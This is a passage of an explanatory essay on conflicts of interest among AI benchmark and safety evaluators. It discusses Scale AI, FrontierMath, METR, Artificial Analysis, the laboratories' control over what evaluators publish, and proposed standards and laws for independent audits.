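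Design Arena's scores are also less certain at first than Arena's. According to Sacra, Design Arena considers a model's score reliable after about 200 comparisons. The rough formula for Arena's scores gives an interval of about ±48 points after 200 votes, compared with ±22 at Arena's minimum of 1,000. If a laboratory could pick the best of ten identical variants after 200 votes each, luck would add about 38 points to the winner's score. Sacra lists private evaluations among the services that laboratories buy, and this gain could carry over into public scores if Design Arena counts votes from private tests.

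Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to its research and does paid private testing for AI companies. Its founders told the Latent Space podcast in January 2026 that nobody pays to appear on its public site. They also described a "mystery shopper" policy, under which staff open accounts that a provider can't trace to the company and test what ordinary customers get. Laboratories sometimes give Artificial Analysis early access so that it can publish results on launch day. Testing the public version from an untraceable account afterwards would expose a switch between versions like the one Meta made with Llama 4.

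This policy protects the tests better than a promise of neutrality would, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Artificial Analysis staff still choose which tests go into the company's overall index and how much each one counts. Two of the company's early backers, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, took jobs at Meta in 2025, so Artificial Analysis has also had investors with ties to a company it ranks.

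### Scale AI before and after Meta's investment

Scale AI pays people to write and grade examples that laboratories use for training. In May 2024 it also began publishing the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models on questions that Scale keeps private. This makes it harder for laboratories to train on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them.

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) pointed out that Scale was ranking models from OpenAI and Cohere while listing both companies as customers. They worried about deliberate favours, but also about two problems that could arise even when everyone acts in good faith. The training examples a customer buys from Scale may resemble the test questions. And if the same people write the examples and grade the test, they may prefer models that have learned to answer as they do.

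To estimate the second effect, the researchers used two AI models of similar strength, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of two companies' human experts. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then both judged the two copies' answers to 805 new questions.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
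|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 | 489 |

The copy trained on Claude's answers came out 81 points ahead with Claude as judge and 7 points behind with GPT-4o. Chance can't easily explain so large a difference. However, Bansal and Maini calculate a separate bias for each judge, 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, from the same gap of 93 preferences. Without a neutral third judge, the experiment can't show whether each judge favoured the copy trained on its own answers or only one did. Human experts may also behave differently from AI models, which other researchers have found to favour their own writing.

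Bansal and Maini said they did not see this effect in Scale's actual rankings. They suggested that evaluators publicly disclose any financial ties that could bias them, and recommended that organisations that help train models not also evaluate them. The paper had its own conflict of interest, because Maini also worked at DatologyAI, another company that prepares training data.

Three months later, Scale's ownership became a bigger concern than its customers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, without voting rights. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory but kept a seat on Scale's board. OpenAI wound down its work with Scale, and Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer, planned to do the same. Press reports at the time suggested that Meta's rivals mainly feared it would learn about their research from the data they ordered, so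 their departure is weak evidence of whether they trusted Scale's rankings.

Scale continued to rank Meta's rivals on its leaderboards. In September 2025 it added a harder programming test and SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by users' votes and competes directly with Arena. There is no public evidence that Scale has favoured Meta in any of its rankings. Meta's 49% stake in Scale is nevertheless a much closer tie than any known between Arena and a laboratory, and it is nearly five times the threshold in the European Union's rule on shareholders of credit rating agencies.

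Researchers could look for favouritism at Scale, as others did at Moody's, by checking whether Meta's models began to do better on Scale's rankings than on comparable tests after June 2025. Meta has released few models since then, so researchers would probably detect only a large effect.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch revised its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Most readers had not known that OpenAI had paid for it.

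Many of the mathematicians had not known either. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch had told only some contributors that a lab was paying, and had not named the lab. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

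OpenAI also owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the solutions. It had promised not to train on them, but only verbally. Even if it kept that promise, it could have used the problems to choose between versions of a model, much as providers do with private testing on Arena, though there is no evidence that it did.

After the criticism, Epoch published an account of what OpenAI owned and could see. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they started work. It also prepared a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When OpenAI paid for a harder set later in 2025, Epoch disclosed the arrangement and withheld 20 of that set's 50 problems.

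Withholding 50 problems is a useful but weak check. If a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions its maker has seen, its score on the other 50 would have to fall to about 12% before chance became an unlikely explanation for the gap. A laboratory could therefore gain several percentage points from its access without anyone being able to tell.

Epoch ran a more informative test in April 2025, when it gave the released version of o3 a score of about 10%. Epoch offered innocent explanations, including that the set of problems had changed and that OpenAI may have used more computing power in December. OpenAI had also tested a different version of the model in December. The low score doesn't prove that OpenAI misused the problems, but customers who relied on the 25% figure would have expected too much.

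The agreement to keep OpenAI's name secret did more damage than the payment. If Epoch had named its sponsor in November, mathematicians could have taken that into account when deciding whether to take part, and reporters would have known in December that OpenAI had seen most of the answers. Arena's users are in a better position because they can find out that laboratories pay Arena, though not how much each one pays.

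### METR takes no payment but needs permission

METR goes furthest in refusing laboratories' money. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier laboratories. Donors supply nearly all its income, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. An evaluator can therefore raise a lot of money without selling anything to laboratories, at least for research on catastrophic risks. Donors may be less willing to fund rankings of chatbots by popularity.

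Donors to an evaluator can also have interests in AI companies. METR lists donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. This connection is less direct than a payment from Anthropic, and nothing suggests that it has affected METR's findings.

METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the laboratories' models. It could pay the ordinary price for much of this, but it can't buy access to models that a laboratory uses only internally, which are the ones it most wants to study.

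For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company approved what confidential information METR could publish, and METR then wrote a public report on all four. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but, unlike under some earlier agreements, had no right to approve it.

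But each company could leave the project without public notice until it approved the use of its information. A company that disliked its private report could have left before the public one, just as a provider can withdraw an unreleased model from Arena. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.

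METR acknowledged that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this had influenced some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the omissions it describes seem minor. But a ranking consists entirely of comparisons, so an evaluator under the same pressure would find it very hard to publish one.

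An earlier case, METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, gives some idea of what companies remove. Sato, a METR researcher, said the cuts were details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. Outsiders have to trust METR on this, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to comment on laboratories using non-public information.

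Other evaluators think METR's position on payment is too strict for a whole industry. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they do in established industries. This argument has some force, because a field that relied on a few donors would be small and would have to study what those donors cared about. But customers' fees distorted credit ratings and pollution audits, which are also part of established industries.

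Publicly funded evaluators also need access from laboratories. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't depend on laboratories' fees, but it tests unreleased models mostly under voluntary agreements with them. The institute is also part of a government that has other business with the laboratories. In July 2025 Britain signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered investment in data centres, the use of AI in public services, and sharing more technical information with the institute. Ministers who want that investment might prefer not to embarrass OpenAI.

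The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme that evaluates AI models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. If developers never see the test questions, they can't gain the kind of advantage that OpenAI's access to FrontierMath made possible.

### Laboratories' control over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the companies' private negotiations with evaluators told Reuters that both companies were asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

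The negotiations concerned "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a laboratory and have access similar to an employee's. The companies feared that they could reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Possible safeguards included having laboratory staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from working inside two laboratories at once.

The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator with that much access could learn how a company trains its models. But if a model behaves dangerously because of how its maker trained it, a report can't explain the cause without describing the training method. Another person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that this overlap between company secrets and safety findings leads to arguments and redactions.

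According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. With new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

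Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but Anthropic confirmed part of the account in its reply. Its rule for new firms is also worrying, because a new evaluator has the least freedom when it most needs a good reference. That gives it a strong reason to be agreeable until Anthropic trusts it.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR takes no fee, but Anthropic still decides whether to give it access. Refusing payment therefore removes one way a laboratory can put pressure on an evaluator, but the evaluator still depends on the laboratory for access.

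Anthropic has also hired an evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic is paying for the evaluations directly, though it said that pooled or government money would be better and that neither was available yet. Accenture's size gives it some protection. Its yearly revenue is about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic's $1 billion all went to Accenture in fees, it would make up about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue over the five years. But Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so an unfavourable report could damage a product its own staff rely on.

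### Standards for independence

Anthropic announced the Accenture deal on 18 September 2026. The same day, a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with conditions that the arrangement seems to break. Under AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an embedded evaluator should meet three conditions about money:

- No frontier AI company should own or govern it.
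- It should have no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- It should accept no payment that depends on what it finds.

The letter also calls for evaluators to control their own reports. Laboratories could request redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or intellectual property. Under the letter's proposals, funding would continue after an unflattering finding, which would address a paid evaluator's biggest worry.

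The conditions apply only to evaluators working inside laboratories, so a public ranking doesn't break them. They still matter to Arena because it has said it wants to be the neutral third party that checks whether AI is safe in real use. Arena would fail the second condition because it sells evaluations to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Design Arena would fail it for the same reason, and Scale would probably fail the first because Meta owns 49% of it. Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis, signed the letter in a personal capacity, although his company's private testing for AI companies could also disqualify it from working inside laboratories.

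The Forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, covers third-party evaluations more generally and comes with a checklist. Transluce's *Governance* dates it to 4 December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, so evaluators wrote the standard for their own work.

AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its checklist covers people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not those who have just left or are discussing a job. Scientific journals' disclosure rules usually cover a longer period, which is the previous 48 months at one journal Bak-Coleman cites. AEF-1 also requires an evaluator to disclose shares held by a competitor of the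 developer, but doesn't expressly forbid that competitor from controlling the evaluator.

Bak-Coleman found examples of both gaps. One evaluator in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR's checklist correctly lists "No" for the question about simultaneous employment. METR appears to have disclosed the talks itself, which the checklist didn't require. OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

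In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman also objects that many of the Forum's twelve members share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. Some overlap is hard to avoid when few people know how to test advanced models, and none of these examples shows that an evaluator softened a finding. But the gaps in the checklist would be easy to close, and a question about jobs in the past four years would be almost no burden for an honest evaluator.

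Arena could voluntarily adopt AEF-1 for its own evaluations. It would then have to disclose any stakes that laboratories hold in it and any staff who also work for those laboratories. The standard would be less useful for revealing that a venture capital firm has invested in both Arena and a laboratory because, according to Bak-Coleman, it lets an evaluator's donors keep similar holdings undisclosed.

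### Who should pay, and whom the law reaches

Several proposals would separate the laboratories' money from their choice of evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that laboratories pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would fund and accredit evaluators. In Gujarat, the central pool was combined with random assignment and outside checks. A fund run by the laboratories would lack those protections if they could still decide which evaluators it supported.

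Illinois passed the first US state law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

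In Europe, a code of practice that most leading laboratories have signed generally calls for independent outside evaluation of the most capable models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report published by its AI Office, covers how qualified and independent those evaluators should be. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) also gives guidance for third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union.

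None of these measures would require Arena to disclose its customers or change its testing rules. The Illinois audits cover companies that develop frontier models, and Arena only ranks models. If a developer hired Arena as its auditor, the independence requirement could disqualify Arena, but the law still wouldn't cover its public ranking. General consumer protection law is more likely to cover the ranking, if courts accept the San Francisco City Attorney's argument against U.S. News about disclosing payments.
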